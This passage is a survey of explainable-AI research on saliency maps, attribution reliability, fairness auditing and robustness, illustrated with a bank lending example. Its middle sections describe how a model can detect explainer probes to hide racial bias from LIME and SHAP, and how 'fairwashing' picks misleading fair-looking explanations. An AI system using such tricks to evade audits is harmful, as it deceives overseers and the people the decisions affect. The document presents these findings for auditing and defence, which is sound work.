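Adversarial training made the maps only slightly clearer in Ross and Doshi-Velez's study, but Tsipras and colleagues found a striking improvement a year later. The gradients of their robust networks followed the edges of objects, while those of standard networks looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues judged this by eye and called the experiments exploratory. A likely reason for the different results is that Ross and Doshi-Velez used a weak form of the training, with single-step attacks and unaltered images mixed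 in, while Tsipras and colleagues trained against many-step attacks.

Making the network robust reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network was 92.2% accurate, but its accuracy fell to zero when attackers could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range. A network trained against such attacks got 41.9% right under attack, but only 79.6% on ordinary photographs. Training against changes a quarter as large lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three percentage points. Adversarial training also takes longer, and even the weak form that Ross and Doshi-Velez used nearly tripled the time for each training step.

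Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, asked why the maps improve. They define robustness at an image *x* as the distance from *x* to the nearest image that the network would classify differently. In a linear model with weights *w* and no constant term, this distance is

|*w* · *x*| / ‖*w*‖ = ‖*x*‖ · |cos(angle between *x* and *w*)|.

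If two images have the same overall brightness ‖*x*‖, the weights therefore more closely resemble the one further from the boundary, either directly or as a photographic negative. In a linear model, the weights are also the saliency map, so the model's robustness at an image and the map's resemblance to that image are the same quantity, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment.

They then trained networks with a range of gradient penalties and compared robustness with alignment. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, but the two were not visibly correlated across individual photographs. On handwritten digits, the correlation held for individual images too, but alignment stopped rising once the networks became very robust. Etmann and colleagues conclude that the link is stronger the more a network behaves like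 a linear model around each image. A bank that made its network robust could therefore expect clearer maps on average, but it couldn't infer from one decision's robustness that the map for that decision was good.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. A network may recognise a digit partly by an empty area, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The pixels in that gap are black and have the value zero, so slopes there add nothing to the match between map and image. A map that correctly highlighted the gap could therefore score worse than one that ignored it.

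### Newer evidence

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, confirm that the maps become sparser, meaning that fewer pixels have large slopes. They measured the share of slopes below a fixed threshold in networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That share would also rise if every slope shrank equally, so they also measured Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the slopes' overall size, and it rose too. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with a small permitted change were about as accurate as normal ones but already had sparser maps.

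Training against attacks with a limit on overall size did not raise Hoyer sparsity. This fits the bank's formula, where deleting the weak inputs hardly helped against such attacks. The extra sparsity therefore seems to depend on training against attacks with a separate limit on each pixel. Maps can still become easier to read without such training. Ross and Doshi-Velez, and Etmann and colleagues, both reported clearer maps after penalising the squared slopes, which corresponds to limiting the overall size of the change.

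Lunk and colleagues also prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the size of the network grow and the permitted change shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, in the limit, a classifier with the lowest possible error. If there are several, it selects one with the best balance of small average slopes and low complexity. Within Rudin's Rashomon set, mild adversarial training therefore favours models with sparse slopes. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and it uses a variant of the standard objective, although the two objectives gave very similar results in the experiments.

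*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) provides the main qualification to these favorable results. It compared normal and adversarially trained networks on three sets of images. The table shows the change from the normal network to the robust one. Concentration is a Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels account for most of the map. Instability is higher when the map changes more relative to the change in the network's output.

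| Images | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concentration of map | Instability of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 89.9% → 79.9% | 9.5% → 67.7% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9% → 80.5% | 4.8% → 54.3% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNette) | 96.3% → 70.8% | 1.6% → 12.2% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

The maps became more concentrated, and adding random noise to the image changed them less. However, they became less stable relative to the network's output, so a map could change noticeably while the output barely changed. The result was especially poor on ImageNette, where the network lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy, still failed under most attacks, and had a map hardly more concentrated than before.

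Bhusal and colleagues recovered some of the stability by adding a filter that blurs the network's intermediate values. The filter removed more than half of the extra instability on clothing images and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNette by another four points. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the filtered networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Those ratings reflect how convincing the maps looked, since participants couldn't see whether the maps matched what the network computes.

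Even a sharp and faithful map shows where a network is sensitive without showing what it has recognised there. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a scan in which the highlighted area is shaped like a kidney. The doctor recognises a kidney, but the network may be responding to something else in the same place. They regard attributions for health records as more useful, because an entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning by itself. Most entries on a loan application do too, but almost all the evidence that robustness improves explanations comes from image classifiers, so it gives little guidance about application forms and even less about language models.

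### When the explanation changes and the decision does not

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou applied adversarial attacks to explanations. For several widely used attribution methods, they found changes to a photograph that were too small to see and left the predicted class the same, but made the explanation highlight a different part of the picture.

A saliency map displays slopes, so it can reverse while the score stays practically the same. For example, adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000*x*) to a score never changes it by more than 0.001, so the ripple will almost never affect a decision. But the ripple's slope is cos(1000*x*), which swings from +1 to −1 when *x* moves by about 0.003. For a single-layer model, Bhusal and colleagues prove that the change in the map is at most the product of the model's greatest curvature, the squared length of its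 weights, and the change in the input. Adversarial training limits how much the error can rise near each training image but doesn't directly limit curvature, which may be why their robust networks still had unstable maps.

If a bank had to explain its decisions with such maps, two scans of the same payslip could produce the same refusal but different reasons. To guard against this, a regulator could require the bank to explain slightly altered copies of an application and report how often the reasons agree. But a bank that told every refused applicant "insufficient income" would pass this test, even when that reason was false. An unstable explanation may also be accurate, if the network's slopes really do change that quickly. In that case the network is at fault, and smoothing the explanation would only hide the problem.

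### Explanations that ignore the network

Some explanations are stable because they depend little on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which Crook and colleagues cite in defence of some post-hoc methods, describes two checks for this. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. A saliency map that depends on what a network has learned should look different after either change.

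Maps of the raw slopes changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method known for crisp pictures, barely did. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without identifying what the photograph shows. People had found these maps convincing because they showed the object's outline.

In the early work on robust networks, researchers judged maps by whether they followed the edges of objects. Those maps do depend on the network, because they showed raw slopes, which pass the randomisation checks. But a person looking at a map can't tell whether its edges come from the network or from the photograph, which is a reason for caution about these judgements.

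A duty to explain could require at least these checks. Before sending applicants any explanations, the bank would have to show that they change when its engineers scramble the network. The weight check takes little compute, but it requires access to the weights, so an outside auditor can't run it without the bank's cooperation. Passing it rules out one kind of failure but doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

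### Methods that disagree

Two attribution methods can give different explanations for the same decision even if both work as intended. Suppose a network's score rises with income up to 40,000 and is flat above that. A gradient method measures how much a small increase in income would change the score, so it gives income no importance for an applicant who earns 50,000. SHAP compares her score with the average applicant's, and it gives income a positive contribution because her income puts her score above that average.

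If the law requires only "the main reasons", the bank can choose the explanation method and therefore, to some extent, the reasons it gives. This is especially dangerous if the bank has discrimination to hide. The rule would need to specify the question the explanation must answer, or at least require the bank to choose its method before it sees any results.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose treating agreement between explanation methods as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. Because all the methods may agree and still be wrong, Schuster and Boge first require each method to give consistent explanations for related cases. They note that there is usually no ground truth, or independently known correct explanation,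 to compare with.

Agreement between explanation methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Many popular methods for images start from the same gradient, so they may agree because they share a flaw. Requiring agreement also makes little sense when the methods answer different questions, as in the income example. Cinà and colleagues accept that methods may disagree and that noise or a deliberate attack can distort their explanations, but see no decisive reason to abandon the methods. They argue that every technology can fail in some ways and that users can allow for the known ones. They still recommend a simple, readable model wherever possible.

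### A formal limit on attributions

The most general objection is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a particular case.

The proof applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, as SHAP's add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. The proof also assumes that the model may be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks, and that the person knows nothing about the model except its attributions.

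Suppose, for example, that a bank's network uses only income, and the score rises with income everywhere. With a single input, SHAP's attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score, 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24. Now change the network only for incomes within a few hundred of hers, so that the score falls there as income rises but is still 0.36 at her exact income. The average hardly changes, so the attribution stays at about −0.24. A small pay rise would raise her score under the original network and lower it under the altered one, and she can't tell from the attribution which network the bank uses.

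The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often real networks behave like this. It also doesn't cover the raw gradient, since slopes don't generally add up to the difference between two scores. The argument fails if the bank uses a linear formula and says so, because a formula with fixed weights can't reverse direction around one applicant's income. In principle, training that limited how quickly a network's slopes can change would also rule out some of the troublesome networks. The instability that Bhusal and colleagues measured suggests that adversarial training alone doesn't reliably impose such a limit.

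Whether SHAP values serve a duty to explain depends on what applicants want to know. If they want to know how the bank arrived at 0.36 rather than 0.60, SHAP divides the difference among the inputs under a stated rule. If they want to know what would have got them the loan, a list of SHAP values doesn't tell them, even if every value is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to learn and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. For the refused applicant, that would mean searching for a counterfactual explanation.

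## Can an explanation show that a model is unfair?

A refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have got her the loan, but she may also suspect that the bank treats people like her worse than others. Norvig argued in 2017 that examining a large number of decisions can settle such a suspicion, while a single explanation can't. An invented example lets us check his claim with numbers.

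### A gap that no single letter reveals

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for the same kind of loan. In both groups, collateral is spread evenly from 0 to 100,000. The bank refuses 200 applicants from group A and 350 from group B. Every refusal letter gives the reason as "insufficient collateral".

None of these letters looks suspicious. An applicant from group B who offered 30,000 might learn that 40,000 would have been enough, and that could be true. To notice a problem, she would have to know how the bank treated hundreds of other people.

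The totals show the gap immediately. It is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 points. A gap of more than seven standard errors is almost certainly not chance. Differences in collateral can't account for it either, because both groups have the same distribution. On this point Norvig is right.

Comparing approval rates requires many applicants, however. With 50 in each group, the standard error would be about 9 points, and a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Someone also has to decide how large a gap is too large. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) describes the "80% rule" that American agencies apply to hiring, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the other group's rate indicates discrimination. The bank approves 80%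 of group A and 65% of group B, a ratio of 0.81, so it would just pass.

### What the totals leave out

At least two different lending rules would produce exactly these totals. Under a rule by group, the bank demands 20,000 of collateral from group A and 35,000 from group B. Under a rule by district, it ignores the group but demands 40,000 in certain postcodes and 15,000 everywhere else. If 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in those postcodes, and collateral has the same distribution in every district, the refusal rates are

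- group A: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%
- group B: 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 40% = 35%.

The bank would have to repair these rules differently, but it can't tell from the totals which one it has. Rerunning each application with only the group changed, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest, would not always help. This would change the decision for the 150 people in group B who offered between 20,000 and 35,000 if the bank used the rule by group, but it would change no decisions under the rule by district, where the gap is just as large.

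An analyst could find the rule by district by breaking the totals down by postcode, since refusal rates would then be the same for both groups. But she would first have to suspect the postcode, and with dozens of inputs there are many ways to break the totals down. Feature attributions can narrow the search. *Beyond XAI* (2023) describes using SHAP to calculate each input's share of the gap between two groups. A person's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. If an analyst averages each input's values within each group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's, the differences add up to the gap between the groups.

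If a refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0, the average over the bank's 2,000 applicants is 0.275. Under the rule by district, the SHAP value of the postcode averages −0.075 in group A and +0.075 in group B, while that of collateral averages zero in both. The postcode therefore accounts for the entire 15-point gap in refusal rates between the groups.

The SHAP values for single applicants give a different impression. If the applicant with 30,000 lives in one of the stricter districts, collateral contributes 0.41 to her refusal and the postcode 0.31. Collateral has the largest value in all 550 refusals, so a bank that calculated SHAP honestly and reported only the main reason would send the same 550 letters as before. Explanations can still reveal a bias if someone collects enough of them and compares them across groups.

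With this clue, the bank could drop the postcode and apply a threshold of 27,500 to everyone, which would refuse 27.5% of each group. Its predictions might become less accurate if people in the stricter districts default more often, and SHAP can't show whether that would justify the old rule. A deep network might also infer the postcode from another input, such as the branch where the applicant banks, so the bank would have to check the totals again after retraining.

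### Why a low score for race proves little

Many people hope that explanation will bring fairness. According to *Beyond XAI*, of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also mention fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined what researchers claim about these benefits. They started from 1,003 database records, followed citations, and ended with 175 articles from 2016 onwards. They sorted the claims into seven types: that explanations promote fairness in general, help people measure unfairness, help them find its sources, help them reduce it, inform their judgement of what is fair, make systems seem fairer, and let people apply their own idea of fairness. They found that many of the claims were vague, lacked any ethical justification, or exceeded what the methods can do.

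A low attribution for race or sex doesn't show that a model treats groups equally, though it is often misread that way. Deck and colleagues explain that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. It isn't sufficient because other inputs can carry the same information. For example, an applicant's group has an attribution of exactly zero under the bank's rule, which uses district instead.

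A model doesn't have to ignore group membership to be fair, because equal treatment sometimes requires using it. Deck and colleagues give the example of tests that predict success at college. Students with more money can pay for coaching and retake the exam, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes the group as an input can correct for this. The language of hate speech also varies with its target, so engineers who remove every group-specific pattern from a detector may leave it with the patterns that work for the largest group. Several articles in the review nevertheless propose automatically deleting a sensitive input once a LIME explanation indicates that the model relies on it.

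All of this assumes that the attributions accurately reflect how the model makes decisions. A bank that wants to hide unfairness can alter the model so that the explanation method makes it look fair, or leave the model unchanged and choose an explanation that does the same.

### A biased model that LIME and SHAP reported as harmless

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered copies of a record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that these copies are easy to tell apart from real records. In their experiments, LIME made its copies by adding random noise to every value, which can produce records of people who could not exist. SHAP replaces some of a person's values with typical values from other records, which can produce odd combinations. A dishonest company could therefore build a model that recognises the copies and makes fair decisions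 only on them.

They built such a model from three parts:

1. A biased classifier, which decides entirely by a sensitive input. On the Florida data behind the COMPAS debate, it labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.
2. A harmless classifier, which decides by something unrelated to race, such as a made-up input with random values.
3. A detector, which distinguishes real records from altered copies. To train it, they made altered copies of the real records, labelled each record as real or altered, and fitted a standard classifier to the labels.

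The combined model uses the detector to check whether each record looks real. If it does, the biased classifier decides, and otherwise the harmless one does. Real defendants therefore get racist decisions, while LIME and SHAP base their explanations mostly on the harmless classifier's answers.

Slack and colleagues tested this attack on data about 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the German data, the biased classifier used only sex, and the harmless one used the size of the loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack moved the top attribution away from the sensitive input, and how often the combined model made the same decision as the biased one on real records it had not seen in training.

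| Data | LIME fooled | Same decisions (LIME version) | SHAP fooled | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other input zero before the attack. Afterward, it gave race zero and the made-up input 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. The detector used in the attack on SHAP sometimes misclassified real people as altered copies, so the combined model discriminated less. When the harmless classifier used two made-up inputs instead of one, the attack stopped race from ranking first for only 67% of defendants, because SHAP has to divide the whole score among the inputs and assigned some of it to race.

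The attack also has to suit the method. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so an auditor who used both would have a better chance of catching them. *SHLIME* (2025) addresses how to make the two methods resist such models. Comparing the combined model's decisions by race or sex on real records is a much simpler check that already works. The model still discriminates against real people, and its detector cannot hide the decisions the bank actually made, so the comparison would show an enormous gap. Slack and colleagues chose an extreme bias, and a subtler one would take more records to detect.

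### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows how a company can deceive an auditor without changing its model. The paper defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Many simple rule lists can approximate the same black box, so a dishonest company can search for one that matches most of the real decisions and looks fair, then present it as the explanation.

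The search adapts software from Rudin's group that finds short, accurate rule lists. For each candidate it calculates

(1 − β) × disagreement with the black box + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising β makes the explanation look fairer but less like the black box. The software lists 50 candidates, and the company picks the most convenient.

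Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a group of people who sue and demand one explanation for all the decisions made about them. On American census data, where the model predicts who earns over $50,000, the black box had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The rule list chosen to explain it had an unfairness of 0.058 and matched 90.8% of its decisions. On the Florida data, the rule list cut the unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080 but matched only 74.8% of the decisions. A separate auditing program ranked sex as the second most important input to the census model but the least important in the rule list.

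If a regulator required explanations to match the model in 90% of cases, the kind of standard Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed, it would reject the Florida rule list but accept the one for the census data. Checking the explanation on new cases would help a little, because the match was slightly worse for people outside the suing group.

Explanations for individuals are even easier to falsify because they have to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected. In each case, the model also favoured men among the woman's neighbours, the people most similar to her in the data. With β at 0.9, the software found a rule list for every woman that gave the same decision as the black box and showed no unfairness among her neighbours. Each woman would receive an explanation that correctly states her result but falsely presents the process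 behind it as fair.

### Can people judge fairness from an explanation?

Even an honest explanation is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. The studies that Deck and colleagues cite have mixed results. Lee and colleagues (2019) concluded that people could judge whether an algorithm matched their own idea of fairness once they had seen its standards and an explanation of the outcome. Binns and colleagues, and Dodge and colleagues, found that some types of explanation help people recognise unfairness, though this depends heavily on the setting.

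Other work measures whether people feel that a decision is fair, rather than whether it is fair. Shulner-Tal and colleagues suggest that when the result is favourable, people may consider the system fair with almost any style of explanation. Starke and colleagues report that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased. That is the right reaction to a biased system, but to show that explanations improve judgement, an experiment must also check that they don't lower the ratings of a fair system. Schoeffer and colleagues suspect that misleading explanations may lead people to accept wrong recommendations or override correct ones.

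In the loan example, the 550 refused applicants couldn't detect group unfairness however carefully they read their letters, because the letters contain nothing about other people. They would learn far more about group fairness from a letter that added "we refused 20% of group A and 35% of group B" than from a better account of their own case. Deck and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that fairness audits don't need explanations at all, and warn that relying on human judgement to check outcomes can be misleading.

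### Explanations that serve some groups worse

An explanation method can also be unfair if its explanations are less faithful for one group than for another. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants belong to group A, and the explanations match the network for 92% of group A but only 72% of group B. The overall figure is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which sounds acceptable even though more than a quarter of group B get a wrong explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues studied such differences in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites their work as evidence that the faithfulness of LIME and SHAP can differ between parts of the population, and that explanations can therefore be biased.

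Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, looked for a related gap in hate-speech detection, between the groups that posts are about rather than the groups that receive explanations. Their data contain 20,148 social-media posts in which people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They compared these words with the ones that attribution methods highlighted. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score for BERT, an older language model, was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees.

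Talukdar and colleagues then trained a newer model, RoBERTa, to predict the marked words and to remove information about the targeted group from its internal values. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 0.058 to 0.030, and accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8% to 76.3%. Most of the reduction in the gap came from removing the group information. Doubling the weight on removal narrowed the gap further, to 0.024, but lowered accuracy by half a point.

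The scores measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person would say, not faithfulness. A model trained to predict the marked words may highlight them only because of that training. The smallest groups, such as refugees, had few posts, so their averages are uncertain.

Inequality between explanations is more tangible when they tell people how to succeed next time. Under the rule by district, refused applicants from group A would need another 12,500 of collateral on average, and those from group B about 18,900. Each letter could still state the applicant's shortfall correctly. Deck and colleagues point out that ordinary fairness measures miss this difference because they count refusals, not the effort needed to overcome them. They also cite work by Slack and others showing that a company can manipulate counterfactual explanations to conceal this difference.

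### What happens to explanations when a model becomes fairer

Making a model fairer can also change its explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) measured this in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. They used records of feverish young children who may have a urinary infection (seven inputs), the COMPAS data (nine inputs), and records of heart patients on blood thinners who may suffer a major bleed (210 inputs).

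On each dataset, they trained four types of model twice, once normally and once under a constraint that pushed the error rates for Black and non-Black people closer together. They measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between the two groups, one in the share of true cases the model finds and the other in its rate of false alarms. The constraint reduced this measure from between 0.29 and 0.54 to between 0.03 and 0.16 in the infection data, and from at least 0.31 to at most 0.07 in the COMPAS data.

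They then ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values and compared the rankings before and after. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With seven inputs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.96.

| Model | Infection: accuracy | Infection: rank correlation | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: rank correlation | Bleeding: rank correlation |
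|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The simplest model's explanations hardly changed, while the neural network's changed most. The effect could also differ by race. For the infection network, the correlation was 0.57 among Black children and 0.75 among other children. The bleeding models were already nearly fair, so the constraint had little to correct.

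The largest shift deserves little weight, however. The infection network found 53% of the infections before the constraint and about 1% afterwards. A model that almost never reports an infection makes similar errors in both groups, but no hospital would use it, so its explanations reveal little about what happens when a useful network becomes fairer. Anderson and Visweswaran also read too much into their significance test. The test can show that two rankings are related, but they treat a failure to show this as a sign that the ranking changed. With only seven inputs, even a correlation of 0.93 fails their strictest version of the test. The correlations themselves are a better guide, and they are mostly high outside the neural networks.

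When making a model fairer changes its explanation, the change may be a correction. The infection calculator originally included race as an input, and later analysis found that this made it racially biased. If a model relied too heavily on race, a corrected version should rank its inputs differently. The constrained model can be as explainable as the old one, but doctors who had learned how the old one worked would have to learn how the new one works. In this study, making the models fairer reduced accuracy far more on the infection data, where every model lost between 6 and 13 points.

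### A clue for developers, weak proof for outsiders

Explanations are most useful for fairness when a developer wants to find a bias in her model. She has the real data and the weights, and no reason to deceive herself. She can measure the gap between groups, use attributions to find a suspicious input, change the model and measure the gap again. If the attribution was misleading, she will see that in the second measurement and will have lost only some time. But she can't rely on explanations alone. Deck and colleagues quote a review by Alikhademi and colleagues, which found that many prominent explanation tools lack features that could be critical for detecting bias, and that LIME can't detect biased data or problems in how engineers selected or processed the model.

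An outsider is in a much weaker position, because the bank controls the model, the explanation method and usually what is published. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that the fairness of an explanation depends on what would happen if someone's group were different, and that we can't determine this from observed data without assumptions about causes.

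They also argue that fair-looking outcomes can conceal unfair reasoning. In their illustration, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. An audit of approvals would find nothing wrong. The difference could still matter later, for example if a recession raised debts and pushed one group below the threshold sooner. An auditor could look for this without any attributions, by raising the debts on both applications and comparing how their scores change. But a bank could use a detector like the one Slack and colleagues built to recognise these artificial applications and score them differently. To find the detector, the auditor would need to inspect the code that the bank actually runs.

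Slack and colleagues cite legal and technical work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because its inputs are correlated with race or sex. The rule by district fits on one line, but a reader would have to know who lives in each district to tell that the bank refuses group B more often.

Sometimes, though, an outsider needs an explanation. Kirat and colleagues report that American courts require someone who claims indirect discrimination at work to identify which of the employer's rules causes the gap, and that European law has no equivalent requirement. If American courts held borrowers to the same standard, group B could not win by showing the 15-point gap alone. Its members would have to trace the gap to the postcode, using either the bank's own explanation or lending records detailed enough to find the cause themselves.

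## Do robustness and fairness conflict with each other?

Making a deep network more robust can make it less fair, and fairness measures can conflict with each other. Norvig, LeCun and Weinberger argued, in different ways, for judging deep networks by their results. A bank that took their advice would stop working on explanations and put the effort into robustness and fairness, but it would still face these trade-offs.

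### Why adversarial training favours easy classes

Adversarial training minimises the average error under attack, which can fall a long way while some kinds of input stay almost as vulnerable as before. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured this on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes contain equal numbers of photographs. They trained one network normally and another of the same type adversarially, then attacked both by changing each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The table shows the change from the normal network to the robust one for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

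| Class | Error on ordinary photographs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

Images of cars gained about 66 percentage points of robustness, while images of cats gained only 17 and lost far more ordinary accuracy. The classes are the same size, so a shortage of cat photographs can't be the cause. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with images of house numbers, a larger network, a different limit on the attack, and a defence that averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the image.

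A one-dimensional version of their theoretical example shows how this happens. Suppose a classifier tells cars from cats by a single measurement. Cars average −2 with a standard deviation of 1. Cats average +2 with a standard deviation of 2, so they vary more and are harder to classify. The boundary that makes the fewest errors is at −0.34 if there are equal numbers of each. Suppose an attacker can then shift any photograph's measurement by 1 towards the other class. The averages are in effect −1 and +1 under attack, and the best boundary moves to +0.24.

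| Boundary | Cars: ordinary error | Cats: ordinary error | Cars: error under attack | Cats: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (normal) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| +0.24 (robust) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Moving the boundary towards the cats lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, so by that measure the classifier is more robust. The average falls because cars cluster more tightly than cats, so the shift corrects more errors on cars than it adds on cats. But the classifier gets more cats wrong than before, with or without an attack. Xu and colleagues prove that the best linear boundary always moves towards the more varied class in this kind of example, as long as the attack is too weak to push the average of either class past the midpoint.

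A difference in accuracy between classes such as cats and cars is not unfair to anybody. In lending, the classes would be people who repay and people who default. If people who repay were the more varied class, adversarial training could lead the bank to refuse more of them. This would be a group fairness problem if it affected one group of applicants more than another.

### Some people's photographs are easier to attack

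Even without adversarial training, a network can be more robust for some groups of people than for others. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied normally trained networks and called such differences "robustness bias". For each group, they calculated the share of images that the network classified correctly and that lay further than a distance τ from its decision boundary, and compared these shares across a range of values of τ.

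They used two collections of everyday images and two of faces. One of the face collections, UTKFace, contains about 23,700 faces labeled by race, gender and age, and the networks had to predict the age group. In all the models they tested, predictions tended to be less robust for photographs of Black people than for others, and more robust for photographs of Asian people. In the other face collection, Adience, robustness hardly differed between men and women. The researchers call predicting age from a face a flawed task and used it only to show that the bias can occur.

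Nobody can calculate the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it. A successful attack gives an upper limit, and averaging over noisy copies of the input gives a lower one. They checked both estimates on a simple model whose distances they could calculate. Across 151 classes and demographic groups, the estimate from attacks was right about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest 83% of the time, and the estimate from averaging was right 67% of the time. An auditor using either method could therefore sometimes get the direction of a bias wrong.

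Nanda and colleagues drew two decision boundaries that both classify every example correctly. With the first, an attacker can change the classification of 70% of the cases in one subgroup and 30% in the other. With the second, the attacker can change 30% in both. The two classifiers would score identically on unaltered inputs. Under the proposal to replace explanations with outcome testing, a bank would therefore have to attack its own network and report the results separately for each group to detect such a disparity.

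### Robust training with a fairness budget

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tried to control robustness and group fairness together. They trained models on 45,222 census records to predict who earns over $50,000, the same task as in the fairwashing experiments. Sex was not an input to the models. The attack could change six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

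They measured two gaps between men and women: the parity gap, in the share that the model predicts to be high earners, and the opportunity gap, in the same share among actual high earners. The fairness budget τ limits the training by requiring

(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ

on attacked data. With τ = 0.015, the averages may differ by about 12 percentage points. The table gives the results for a small neural network, first on normal data and then under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among high earners and the accuracy among everyone else. A negative gap means a higher rate for women.

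| Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.3% → 62.8% | 18.6 → 24.2 | 8.0 → 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% → 74.2% | 18.3 → 18.9 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 74.3% → 71.1% | 10.0 → 9.6 | −8.7 → −9.8 |

Adversarial training helped fairness under attack by preventing about 90% of the growth in the parity gap, but it left the original gap almost unchanged. Adding the budget roughly halved the original gap, and the network was still 8 points more accurate under attack than the normal one.

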